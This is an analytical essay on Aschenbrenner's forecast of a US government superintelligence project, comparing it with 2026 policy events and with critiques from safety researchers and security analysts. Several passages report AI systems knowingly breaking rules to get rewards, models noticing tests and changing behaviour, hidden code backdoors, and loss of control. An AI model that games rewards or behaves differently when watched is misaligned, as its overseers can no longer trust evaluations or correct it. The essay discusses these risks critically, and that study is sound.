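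Other readers objected that electricity has no bottleneck comparable to a $100 billion training cluster. Such a cluster is more like a uranium enrichment plant, since it is hard to build, easy to find, and gives whoever controls it power over everything that depends on it. Electricity also has no equivalent of model weights.

Evidence from the models of 2026 supports the objectors on one point. *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (Bailey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 could find software vulnerabilities with minimal prompting, so the dangerous ability was in the model rather than in secret military additions. This makes it less likely that guarding the last few steps would be enough. But the same evidence gives the government a reason to control who can use a model, which it can do without running the lab.

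### The forecast and the record to December 2026

| Part of the forecast | When Aschenbrenner expected it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A frightening demonstration of AI | By about 2026 or 2027 | Largely happened, through AI's hacking ability |
| Alarm in Washington | About 2026 or 2027 | Partly happened |
| Trillions from Congress for chips and power | With The Project | No such appropriation |
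| A merger of the leading labs | With The Project | No merger |
| A core team at a secure site | Late 2026 to 2028 | No public sign of one |
| A coalition of democracies to build superintelligence | With The Project | None |

The predictions that came true involve state pressure on companies, while those that haven't would make up a state project. A company under pressure still decides what to build, but the government limits what it may sell, to whom and on what terms. In a state project, the government decides what gets built and controls the place where the work happens. A government can move from pressure to a project, but it can also apply pressure for decades without doing so, as it does with banks and drug companies.

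The federal program closest to a government AGI project is the Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order in November 2025. It is a national effort to speed up scientific discovery with AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Signs EO Establishing Genesis Mission to Bolster AI Use*. It leaves the frontier labs separate and privately owned.

The government did more about frontier AI in June 2026 than in any earlier month. On June 2 Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under it, the NSA uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order says it may not be read as authority for mandatory licensing.

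Three days later Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in the military and the intelligence agencies. Parts of it resemble the legitimacy argument. Trump promised to protect "the constitutional chain of command" and told agencies to make sure no company could disable or alter an AI system the armed forces depend on. He also ordered a plan for high-security AI computing facilities and offered willing companies help with vetting their staff and protecting their data centers. Aschenbrenner's list of necessary security measures includes much of this.

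However, the memorandum conflicts with The Project on a central point. Trump blamed earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and told agencies to buy the most advanced models from several companies, whereas a merged national lab would be a single vendor. His officials seem to share Aschenbrenner's worry about companies having a say in military decisions, but their remedy is competition and strict contracts.

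On the same day, Trump told reporters that the government might take ownership stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "It would be a beautiful thing," he said, as quoted in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Aschenbrenner expected fear of China and of new weapons to bring the government in. Lichtenberg instead traces this proposal, which sounds like a step toward nationalization, to anger among Trump's own supporters about lost jobs, copyright and the power of a few technologists, and to similar demands from Bernie Sanders. A stake that pays dividends to the public would answer the complaint about who profits, but it need not give the president any say over what the AI does.

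### The Anthropic controls

The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came a week after the memorandum. In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could obtain the models. He barred access by any foreign national, even inside the United States. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, as the company explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and Anthropic could comply only by shutting off both models for every customer.

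Anthropic objected that the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law. A person close to the company told Reuters, in a report carried by Dawn, that officials had tested Fable 5 before its release on June 9 and approved it.

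The legal basis was new and uncertain. According to an export control expert cited in the same report, the Commerce Department had never used this power, which comes from a 2018 law on emerging technologies. Other experts doubted that the power applied, because customers use these models over the internet and nobody ships them abroad. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), called the action a significant new application of the controls that raised questions for the whole American AI industry.

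For a few days in late June, the government helped choose the customers of both leading labs. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on June 26, the day Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for approved organizations, OpenAI released its newest model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. OpenAI had delayed the full launch at the government's request.

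Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30. According to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026), Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on rules for future releases. Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back.

This was the closest the government had come to the sudden action Aschenbrenner predicts. An AI system with dangerous abilities alarmed officials, and they acted within days on untested legal authority. But they restricted customers, and dropped the restrictions in less than three weeks. They left Anthropic in charge of its research and did not ask Congress for money. The ban also covered people in allied countries, which is hard to reconcile with the coalition of democracies that Aschenbrenner expects.

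Bailey complains that officials were making policy deal by deal, with no institution built to measure the risks of frontier AI or to act on them. That fits Aschenbrenner's prediction that the government will be clumsy. It gives less support to his view that The Project will follow, because a government that can't yet test a model reliably is far from being able to run the lab that makes one.

### A lab the Pentagon pushed away

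The Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic also differs from Aschenbrenner's forecast that the state would draw the leading labs into a national effort. After the company refused to give way over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the department designated it a supply-chain risk, which barred contractors from using its AI in their work for the military.

Courts have disagreed about whether the government may designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's parallel designation, made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability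 to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

The majority's reasoning resembles the legitimacy argument, since the judges accepted that a private company's continuing influence over a military tool can be dangerous. But refusing to buy from Anthropic does not put its AI under public command. If the company built a superintelligence while the military was banned from buying its products, its chief executive would have the power Aschenbrenner fears.

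The split rulings also make a takeover by executive order look less certain. In 1952 President Truman seized steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress. A president who tried to take over the labs without a new law would probably face the same legal challenge, and the case could outlast the intelligence explosion.

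### A task force and three bills

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Despite a name that suggests something like The Project, the force will coordinate federal policy and consult companies, consumers and religious groups, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, as Carter reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). A few days earlier, Trump had said that AI executives had signed a voluntary accord under which the industry would in effect police itself. The accord suggests that the government was not about to take over the labs, since it would then have little need for the industry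 to police itself.

Congress has been considering regulation. The AI news site Transformer describes three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), none of which had become law by early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. The FRONTIER Act is milder and would set no binding federal safety standards.

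In 2024, Aschenbrenner dismissed plans to license frontier AI as a "category error" because, he argued, they treat superintelligence as an ordinary product. Congress has so far treated it that way. His complaint that regulation is too slow still has some force, because most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If that happened in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, well after he now expects Claude to have automated nearly all of Anthropic's research.

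### What could still happen by 2028

Aschenbrenner predicted that The Project would begin by 2028, so the forecast has not failed. It also depends on how quickly AI advances. If AGI has not arrived by then, the absence of a project would be weak evidence of what the government would have done if it had.

A secret project is possible. The June memorandum called for a classified annex, and the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from most of Congress. But an appropriation of trillions of dollars, more than the defense budget, would be hard to hide, as would the loss of a few hundred of the labs' best researchers. A congressional commission recommended a Manhattan-style AI program in 2024, and a partial version is easier to imagine, such as a government-owned data center where a few companies train their most dangerous models.

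Supporters of the forecast could reasonably compare the Super Intelligence Force with the Uranium Committee, which also had an important subject but little to do. The full-scale bomb effort began about 26 months after the committee first met in October 1939. At the same pace, a task force announced in October 2026 would be followed by a full-scale project in December 2028, just inside Aschenbrenner's window. That would be a year after automated researchers had become better than any human, according to his latest dates.

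## Why did many AI safety researchers object to the plan?

Many of the AI safety researchers who responded to the essays in the summer of 2024 doubted that anyone could control a superintelligence. If no one can, putting it under government command would not help. Others feared that calling for a national race would help start one. Aschenbrenner could not easily dismiss these critics as skeptics, because they took the technology as seriously as he did.

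### What the critics accepted

Rob Bensinger works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for warning that superintelligence could kill everyone. In *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness* (2024), he agreed with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence looks 5 or 15 years away rather than 50 or more, that mishandling it could kill everyone, and that the labs were "fundamentally unserious" about the main risks and needed much better security. He saw many holes in Aschenbrenner's reasons for the timeline, but he praised the essays' candor about a danger that most public writing plays down.

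Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Aschenbrenner for writing down everything he believed in enough detail for others to argue with, and called him "a worthy opponent". In *The Leopold Model*, Mowshowitz named lab security as their biggest point of agreement and said the case for it holds even if the rest of the argument fails. Aschenbrenner reviewed a draft of that post, and Mowshowitz found their positions were closer than he had realized.

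Gideon Futerman, a researcher at the University of Oxford, conceded less. In *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024), he accepted that better cybersecurity and limits on the spread of model weights could help, but thought ordinary policy could deliver both.

### If nobody can control it

If a superintelligence obeys nobody, it does not matter whether a president or a chief executive ordered its construction. Bensinger expects that a superintelligence would obey nobody if the field continues as it has. He compares superintelligence to a doomsday device that will sooner or later destroy the country that builds it and everyone else. He considers controllable superintelligence a far more speculative idea than superintelligence itself.

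Bensinger also makes a legitimacy argument. The leading labs have said publicly that AI could cause human extinction, and he thinks it absurd to let "any private company or nation" impose that risk on the world. That principle would rule out the US government as well as the companies.

Aschenbrenner, who worked on the problem at OpenAI, addresses it in the *IIIc. Superalignment* section of Situational Awareness. He explains that developers steer today's models largely by having people rate the models' behavior and then training the models to do more of what the raters like. He expects this method to fail once AI is much smarter than the raters. If a model writes a million lines of code in a programming language it invented, no human rater can tell whether the code contains a backdoor, so training can't penalize the model for putting one there. He says that without better methods, nobody can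 guarantee that a superintelligence will tell the truth or obey the law.

Aschenbrenner still thinks the problem is solvable, and he expects developers to "muddle through" in two stages. First they would use several partial methods to align systems somewhat smarter than people. AI assistants could point out suspicious parts of another AI's work, and tools that examine a model's internal workings could detect lies. Developers could also train a model to behave well on problems that people understand, in the hope that it will behave well on harder ones. Aschenbrenner helped test a version of this idea at OpenAI, in which a small model, GPT-2, supervised the much larger GPT-4. The method closed only part of the gap between the two models.

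In the second stage, millions of copies of these first systems would work out how to align much smarter ones. Developers would add other defenses, such as using AIs to monitor other AIs and leaving dangerous biology and chemistry out of the training data. Aschenbrenner expects a true superintelligence to get around most of these defenses, but thinks they would give developers more room for error. He concedes in a footnote that muddling through is "in some sense a terrible plan".

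Aschenbrenner himself raises a problem with the second stage. Developers would rely on automated AI researchers to tell them whether the next system is safe before knowing whether those researchers are honest. He hopes people can check work they could not have done themselves, just as a scientist can judge in hours a paper that took months to write. Mowshowitz doubts that checking the work is easier than doing it in the cases that matter most.

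Bensinger gave three more reasons for doubt in the comments on his post. The plan needs major breakthroughs within a few years from a field that has moved slowly. It also needs a huge bureaucracy to get a long series of technical decisions right when many of its staff will misunderstand AI, which he compares to solving a thirty-digit combination lock. And the plan could fail even if officials did everything right, because superintelligence might take less computing power than Aschenbrenner expects, and then America could not keep it to itself.

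Bensinger wants governments to ban the technology, which he considers a much more ordinary request. But his last point also counts against a ban, because inspectors will struggle to find everyone who is building a superintelligence if it needs only modest computing power.

In the same discussion, Matt Reardon traced the disagreement to how likely each side thinks catastrophe is. He put the figure at about 5% for Aschenbrenner and 90% for MIRI. At 5%, trying to persuade the whole world to stop looks like a bigger gamble than building the system, while at 90% the reverse is true. Another commenter cited a survey that asked alignment researchers whether they agreed that their field was on track to solve alignment before AGI. The most common response was "somewhat disagree".

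The evidence does not settle which number is closer to the truth. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who later co-authored Forethought's work on coups. She found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large risk to human survival or that it poses none. This uncertainty is a problem for both sides, but a bigger one for Aschenbrenner, because his plan would stake everyone's survival on the lower number being correct.

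Part of the disagreement is about which danger is worst. Aschenbrenner writes that misaligned superintelligence is "probably not the biggest AI risk", and worries more about wars, new weapons and permanent dictatorships. Mowshowitz thinks people could lose control even if every AI did what its owner wanted. Companies and armies that handed decisions to faster, cheaper AI systems would beat those that didn't, until the AIs held most of the power. A government chain of command would slow this only if the people in it were willing to lose sometimes to competitors that relied more on AI.

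Even under this objection, it matters who is in command, because someone needs the authority to stop a project. Bensinger wants Washington to lead an alliance that prohibits AI smarter than humans. As a first step, he would confine frontier development to a few computing clusters, all under the same monitoring, with no exceptions for any government. That would take about as much state power over the labs as The Project, through which Aschenbrenner wants the government to build superintelligence.

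### Would a lead buy enough time?

Aschenbrenner's main answer on safety is that America should get far enough ahead of China that it can slow down. He writes in Situational Awareness that with a two-month lead, the country would have no margin for safety and would rush through the intelligence explosion. With a two-year lead, it could stop for six months partway through, or move much of its computing power from making AI more capable to making it safe.

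Mowshowitz replies that this helps only if alignment takes somewhere between a few months and two years to solve, and if the people in charge can tell that they haven't solved it yet. If the problem is easier than that, America doesn't need the extra months and has taken on the risks of a race for nothing. If it would take ten years, a two-year lead would not prevent the disaster.

They would also have to be willing to give up part of the lead. Futerman points out that the Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb program had failed, and that American officials during the Cold War believed in a "missile gap" that did not exist. A government that had spent trillions of dollars in the name of national survival would find it hard to announce that it was safe to wait. Aschenbrenner wants leaders to treat each new generation of superintelligence as seriously as the launch of a military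 operation, but governments at war launch operations on uncertain evidence, especially when they think the enemy is about to move.

### National security or human security

Futerman's broader objection is to how Aschenbrenner presents the threat. Futerman starts from securitization theory, a school of thought in international relations which holds that issues become matters of security when people present them that way. A leader or expert declares that something threatens a group's survival, and if the audience accepts this, measures that would normally be unthinkable become acceptable. Futerman's example is a power plant whose pollution kills ten people a year in a neighboring country. Nobody would expect that country to bomb the plant, but if a missile from across the border killed five people, bombing the launch site would seem a realistic option.

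He then turns to a 2023 doctoral thesis by Nathan Sears on why great powers fail to deal with threats to all of humanity. Sears studied ten cases, including atomic energy, biological weapons, the ozone hole, climate change and AI. In each, one group argued that humanity was in danger and that states should restrain themselves together, while another argued that the nation was in danger and had to stay ahead of its rivals. Sears found that efforts to protect humanity failed when the national argument prevailed. Such efforts at least partly succeeded on the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear proliferation and biological weapons.

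Futerman puts Aschenbrenner firmly on the national side. He counts 31 uses of "national security" in the essays and six of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", three describe a race with China, and only one clearly refers to the danger that AGI poses to everyone. Such counts are crude, but Aschenbrenner's own summary of his position supports the reading, since two of the three principles of his "AGI Realism" are about national security and American leadership.

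Futerman thinks this framing is dangerous because a government that believes it must win to survive won't accept safer options such as a moratorium or a joint international project. The framing also moves decisions into secret institutions, where scientists who urge caution lose influence, as some of the atomic scientists did after 1945.

Sears's cases are weaker support than Futerman suggests. States may describe a problem in national terms because their interests already conflict, and then cooperation would have failed however they described it. The ozone hole was relatively easy to fix because industry could replace the chemicals that caused it. The partial success against nuclear proliferation is also Aschenbrenner's favorite precedent. He attributes it to American military power, which let the United States offer other countries peaceful nuclear technology if they gave up the bomb. The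 case supports both arguments, since the treaty appealed to a common danger and a superpower backed it.

People who speak for humanity may also support using force. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in Time in 2023 that countries enforcing a ban on advanced AI should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike.

### Does describing a race create one?

Futerman calls the essays "performative", meaning that they help bring about the world they claim to describe. Mowshowitz raises a similar worry in terms of decision theory. Aschenbrenner treats China's choice as fixed and concludes that America's best response is to race. But if officials in Beijing reason the same way about Washington, each side races because it expects the other to. Mowshowitz thinks the biggest risk in Aschenbrenner's approach, including the decision to publish, is that it could draw both governments' attention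 to AGI and make cooperation harder.

The reply that describing a race does not create one is partly right, since Washington began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, long before the essays. If a race is coming anyway, keeping quiet about it would only leave people unprepared. But Aschenbrenner goes beyond description in Situational Awareness' *V. Parting Thoughts*, where he dismisses calls for an indefinite pause as "clearly not the way". Futerman objects that this reasoning is circular, because Aschenbrenner says America can't pause since it has to win, and says it has to win partly because pausing won't work.

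Later events give the critics some support. Five months after the essays came out, the congressional commission called for a Manhattan-style program dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. President Trump has since declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). Neither shows that Aschenbrenner caused anything, since many politicians and executives were already talking this way. Talk of a race has also spread without producing The Project, so it does not lead directly to a state takeover.

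Futerman thought AGI might be so expensive that only a national security campaign could pay for it, in which case governments could prevent it by not spending the money. That prediction looks weaker now that private investors have paid for enormous data centers without one. A pause today would mean making companies stop something they are already doing.

### The Manhattan Trap

In December 2024, Futerman and Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, a research group, published *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a criticism that does not depend on how hard alignment is. They accept the two assumptions that make a race attractive and argue that these also make it self-defeating. One is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that states are rational, understand this, and care above all about survival.

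Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers from these assumptions, the first of which is war. Aschenbrenner writes that superintelligence could probably destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. A rival that believed this would have a strong reason to attack American data centers and chip factories first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war small. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which countries that were behind regularly turned to military conflict, though players risk much less than real leaders do.

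They argue that a country could race without much risk of war in only three situations. The first is that its rivals don't understand what superintelligence means, in which case it has nobody to race against. The second is that it keeps the project secret, which would be very hard with data centers of that size. The third is that its rivals think they could still win, in which case the race is close and nobody has time for safety. This directly challenges Aschenbrenner's plan, because the comfortable lead he wants for safety would also give China the strongest reason to attack.

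The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is in general, but argue that the assumptions used to justify racing imply a greater danger. An AI that can defeat every army would be the worst to lose control of. It would also give its owner a decisive advantage only if it improved very fast, which would leave the least time to develop ways of controlling it. The third danger is that whoever controlled such a system could also dominate their own country, as in the coups that Forethought describes.

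They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. The table below shows their illustrative payoffs, with the first country's payoff first in each cell.

| | Second country holds back | Second country races |
|---|---|---|
| First country holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| First country races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the first country thinks the second will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be far from perfect and still prevent a race.

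The result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone and winning. If that payoff were 9, the first country would need to be more than 50% sure that the other would hold back before doing so itself. If it were above 10, racing would be better whatever the other country did. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race even though both would be better off holding back.

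A defender of The Project would therefore deny that states care above all about survival. A country that only wants to be safe gains little from dominating the world, so it has no reason to risk a war or a runaway AI for it. But Aschenbrenner believes that China's rulers want a world order centered on China. He wants America to win for the sake of freedom as well as safety, and he calls the dangers of superintelligence "manageable". Someone with those beliefs would see much more value in winning alone.

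Katzke and Futerman say that America has no reason to race if China has not yet recognized the importance of superintelligence. A defender could also reply that Aschenbrenner expects China to recognize it later and wants America to build its lead before then. That reply avoids the contradiction only if China does so too late to catch up or to attack.

Katzke and Futerman show how even a cautious state might decide to build superintelligence. Suppose America sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. If it regards the two outcomes as equally disastrous, it will choose to build. An agreement that cut the 20% to below 10% would reverse the choice. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could check such an agreement, because the largest data centers are easy to see and a country could keep them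 apart from its other military computers. They concede that this would get harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to use much less computing power.

### The dispute in 2026

Later work has weakened the case for one of the three dangers and strengthened it for another. Rendall and colleagues agree that a race would be dangerous, but they give reasons to doubt that it would lead to a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's program, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over research that looks harmless. They think the risk would rise sharply if one side could see the other's AI undergoing an intelligence explosion.

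These researchers put more weight on loss of control than Aschenbrenner does, and they have evidence that was not available in 2024. They cite reports on two incidents in the summer of 2026, one involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face and the other at the UK AI Security Institute, as signs that AI systems will knowingly break rules to get a reward. They also note that leading models can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes change their behavior as a result. This makes it harder for developers to find every kind of failure in the laboratory first, as Aschenbrenner wants. Dubach's review of Aschenbrenner's predictions, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, also concludes that research on deceptive AI weakens the case for Aschenbrenner's optimism about safety.

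These findings concern systems well short of superintelligence, and investigators were able to study the behavior and reasoning of the agents in the OpenAI incident. That fits Aschenbrenner's hope that people will be able to supervise the first powerful systems. But it provides little evidence about his second stage, in which AIs would supervise much smarter AIs.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. They take up the central idea of *The Manhattan Trap*, that states can prefer restraint without being generous. Their paper is not independent support for Rendall and colleagues, because Leonard Dung worked on both papers.

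Aschenbrenner's latest dates make his safety plan harder to carry out because they leave developers only about a year to finish the first stage.

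## What did national security analysts make of the plan?

The idea of a government AGI project reached Congress within six months of the essays. On November 19, 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study how trade with China affects national security, put such a project at the top of its annual recommendations. Analysts who took up the idea mostly asked whether the United States could carry it out and how China would respond, and few asked who should be in command.

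### The commission's recommendation

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* recommends that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing ..." AGI. It defines AGI as AI that at least matches people in every cognitive domain and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The two halves of this definition are inconsistent, since a system that only matches people does not surpass the best of them. The second half is closer to what Aschenbrenner calls superintelligence.

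The commissioners proposed that Congress authorize and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and AI, cloud and data center companies. They also proposed that the defense secretary give AI supplies a "DX rating", which puts government orders ahead of everyone else's. Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, a newsletter article on the recommendation, explains that the government would then be first in line for every AI chip Nvidia sells, but could not seize anyone's property.

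The commission's proposal is the contractor form of The Project. Commissioner Michael Kuiken, who suggested it to his colleagues, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to be done through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had mostly left the details to the executive branch.

The commissioners' stated reasons are all about China. They argue that the country that leads in key technologies will tip the balance of power in its favor, especially where being first brings a lasting advantage. Kuiken said at a hearing that America would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China reached AGI first (quoted in The Washington Times, 2024). Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024).

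The commission offered little evidence for Helberg's claim. Its summary describes rapid Chinese advances in AI, but also finds that America leads in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. Heavy investment in AI does not by itself show that China is pursuing AGI. The Hyperdimensional article reports finding no other mention of AGI in the nearly 800 pages, says the recommendation reads like an insertion, and guesses that some commissioners were testing the public's reaction to the idea. All twelve commissioners voted for the report, but it contained 32 recommendations, so the vote is weak evidence that they examined this one closely.

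No public evidence shows that the commissioners got the idea from Aschenbrenner. The timing fits, but Kuiken did not mention him to Axios. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris write that people in Silicon Valley had discussed such a project for years before Aschenbrenner brought it into the mainstream. They recall that a researcher took Jeremie aside during a lab tour and asked him to recommend nationalizing frontier research. This happened before their March 2024 recommendations to the government, and so before the essays. Aschenbrenner was therefore less alone inside the labs than he seemed, and he probably made an existing idea easier to propose in public.

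### What could ruin a national project

The Harris brothers work at Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. They spent a year asking how a national superintelligence project might succeed or fail, and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and constitutional lawyers. In November 2024 they toured a working AI data center with former special forces operators, who looked at it as attackers would. Perrigo points out in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that the brothers argue neither for nor against starting a project.

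One of the operators thought he could destroy a key part of the data center, which was worth about $2 billion, for less than $20,000. The brothers asked the head of security how long repairs would take, and he said at least six months and perhaps a year. Simple additions to the site would block the cheapest versions of the attack, but many of the parts an attacker might destroy are on back order for years, and some come only from China.

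The brothers' best example of a weak supply chain is the baseboard management controller, a small chip that monitors a server and keeps running when the server is off. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70% of them, and the brothers expect Chinese intelligence to try to infiltrate it. Moving production of such parts to America would take years, which is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's forecast. He expects the government to start late and in a hurry, so it would have to build with whatever parts it could get.

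The brothers conclude that every frontier lab is "almost certainly CCP-penetrated". They point out that American intelligence agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies, while Chinese agencies do, so the Chinese government may know more about a lab's newest work than the US government does. A former OpenAI researcher told them that two security flaws at the company went unfixed for months, and that together the flaws would have let someone access and copy its most valuable model weights. OpenAI told Perrigo that the claims appeared outdated.

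The brothers also argue that protecting the weights from theft requires protecting the data center from attack. If China disabled the only secure one, the project would have to stop work or move to a less secure site, where the weights would be easier to steal.

Outsiders can't check most of these findings, because the witnesses are anonymous and the brothers blacked out many passages. An article in War on the Rocks (2025), a national security outlet, called the labs "the security equivalent of swiss cheese", but it relied on the brothers' work, so it isn't independent confirmation. Greg Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, separately told Perrigo that criminal gangs had already broken into Nvidia and that Chinese intelligence is far more capable than the gangs.

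Most of the specialists the brothers consulted, including some in the government, thought the government would be bad at running such a project day to day. The brothers therefore suggest that companies build the AI while a government department, probably Energy, supervises security, control of the AI and the chain of command. Investors would earn a return on any models that were safe to sell.

They also take the question of who would be in command more seriously than the commission did. They write that the checks on power in American democracy "simply fall apart in the face of superintelligence", whether a company or the state builds it. An official appointed for four years could end up with more power than any leader in history, despite not having been chosen with that in mind.

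Their remedy is to spread decisions among several people. Leaders responsible for strategy, security and control of the AI would each have to approve the riskiest training runs. Once a system became highly persuasive, nobody would be allowed to use it alone. Overseers would talk directly to the researchers, because the brothers heard from dozens of people that labs filter what the government learns.

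These rules would make it harder for a rogue project director to misuse the system, but would do less to restrain a president who could dismiss everyone whose approval they require. The brothers want the project to answer to elected representatives as the military answers to civilian leaders, the arrangement Patel feared. They leave several of the hardest questions open, including how many people must approve a major decision and how to remove someone who has been compromised.

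### Doubts about the timeline

Two months after the essays came out, Lawfare published a long reply. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that predicting AGI by 2027 required several leaps of faith, the largest being that language models can reason. GPT-4 solved fewer than one in ten multiplication problems once the numbers reached five digits. On a set of abstract puzzles designed to test reasoning beyond the training data, the best model scored 43%, while people averaged 84%. Kannegieter also expected developers to run short of good training data and saw no solution to hallucinations, the false statements that models present confidently.

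Those doubts were reasonable in August 2024, but the one about reasoning has held up poorly. The next month, OpenAI released models that it said could reason like doctoral students in science, according to The Washington Times. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students, enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, so the models could not have copied the answers from their training data. Kannegieter had also cited a survey in which AI researchers gave even odds that AI would automate work like their own by 2060, a date that now looks much too late.

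The doubt that AI can do research is harder to settle with contest results. Kannegieter argued that a model that invents findings and then builds on them would be useless in a laboratory. Graders can check an Olympiad proof within hours, but a false result in a research project, the kind of work the intelligence explosion depends on, may go unnoticed until other researchers have built on it.

Kannegieter also warned that leaders who believe a contest is existential and will be decided within a few years can justify almost anything. Fear of communism led America to support coups in Latin America and to fight in Vietnam. If AGI were ten years further off, there would be time for safety research and diplomacy, and drastic steps such as nationalizing the labs would be unnecessary. Faster progress weakens the claim that there is plenty of time, but it makes the warning more urgent because it gives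 officials better reason to believe the contest will be short.

Jon Lindsay, who studies security and technology at Georgia Tech, is more dismissive. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Lindsay (2025) puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero. He compares talk of AGI to religious prophecy and points out that AI companies, defense contractors and military buyers all gain from it. He describes the same securitization as Futerman but adds a profit motive.

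Lindsay argues that computers don't care about anything, so people must still supply the goals, values and judgment that war requires. Recent progress in AI doesn't directly refute this argument, because it doesn't rest on test scores. He also defines AGI as a single system that exceeds people in every area, which is a harder test than Aschenbrenner's remote worker. But a machine would not need to care about anything to design a weapon that decides a war. And if people keep supplying the goals, it matters even more who those people are.

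Lindsay is more convincing about the ordinary ways AI could harm national security. Leaders might overestimate it and stumble into long wars that it doesn't help them win, or officers might depend on it and lose the habit of thinking for themselves. He also worried more about a financial crash than about superintelligence. AI stocks did fall hard in July 2026, and Aschenbrenner's fund lost much of its value, but AI kept advancing.

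### The missing politics

The earliest of these critics, writing a week after the essays appeared, thought Aschenbrenner had overlooked how America is governed. *The AI guys meet national security* points out that a trillion-dollar training cluster would need permits, environmental approval and protection from antitrust cases. Aschenbrenner would power it with natural gas, and he dismisses the objections as "well-intentioned but rigid climate commitments". The critic thinks he is imagining a "political singularity", a moment around 2027 when AI's potential becomes so obvious that party conflict and regulation stop mattering.

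Covid is Aschenbrenner's best answer, since it did push ordinary politics aside within weeks. But power stations take years to build even if Congress approves the money in a week, so most of the construction would have to come before the emergency that is supposed to make it politically possible. The government also has conflicting aims. When the commission asked for a crash program with the leading AI and cloud companies, other officials were trying to break up Google, which Hyperdimensional calls the largest owner of computing power in the world. In May 2026 a few phone calls stopped even a mild White House order, which makes a political singularity a year later seem unlikely.

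The article's author also raises the issue of consent, complaining that Aschenbrenner expects Americans to give up other goals for AI on the word of the people who stand to gain, and that anyone who objects can expect to be called a traitor. This is a problem for the legitimacy argument, which bases the government's right to command on elections. A project that had to bypass the usual ways for voters to object would have a weaker claim to that right.

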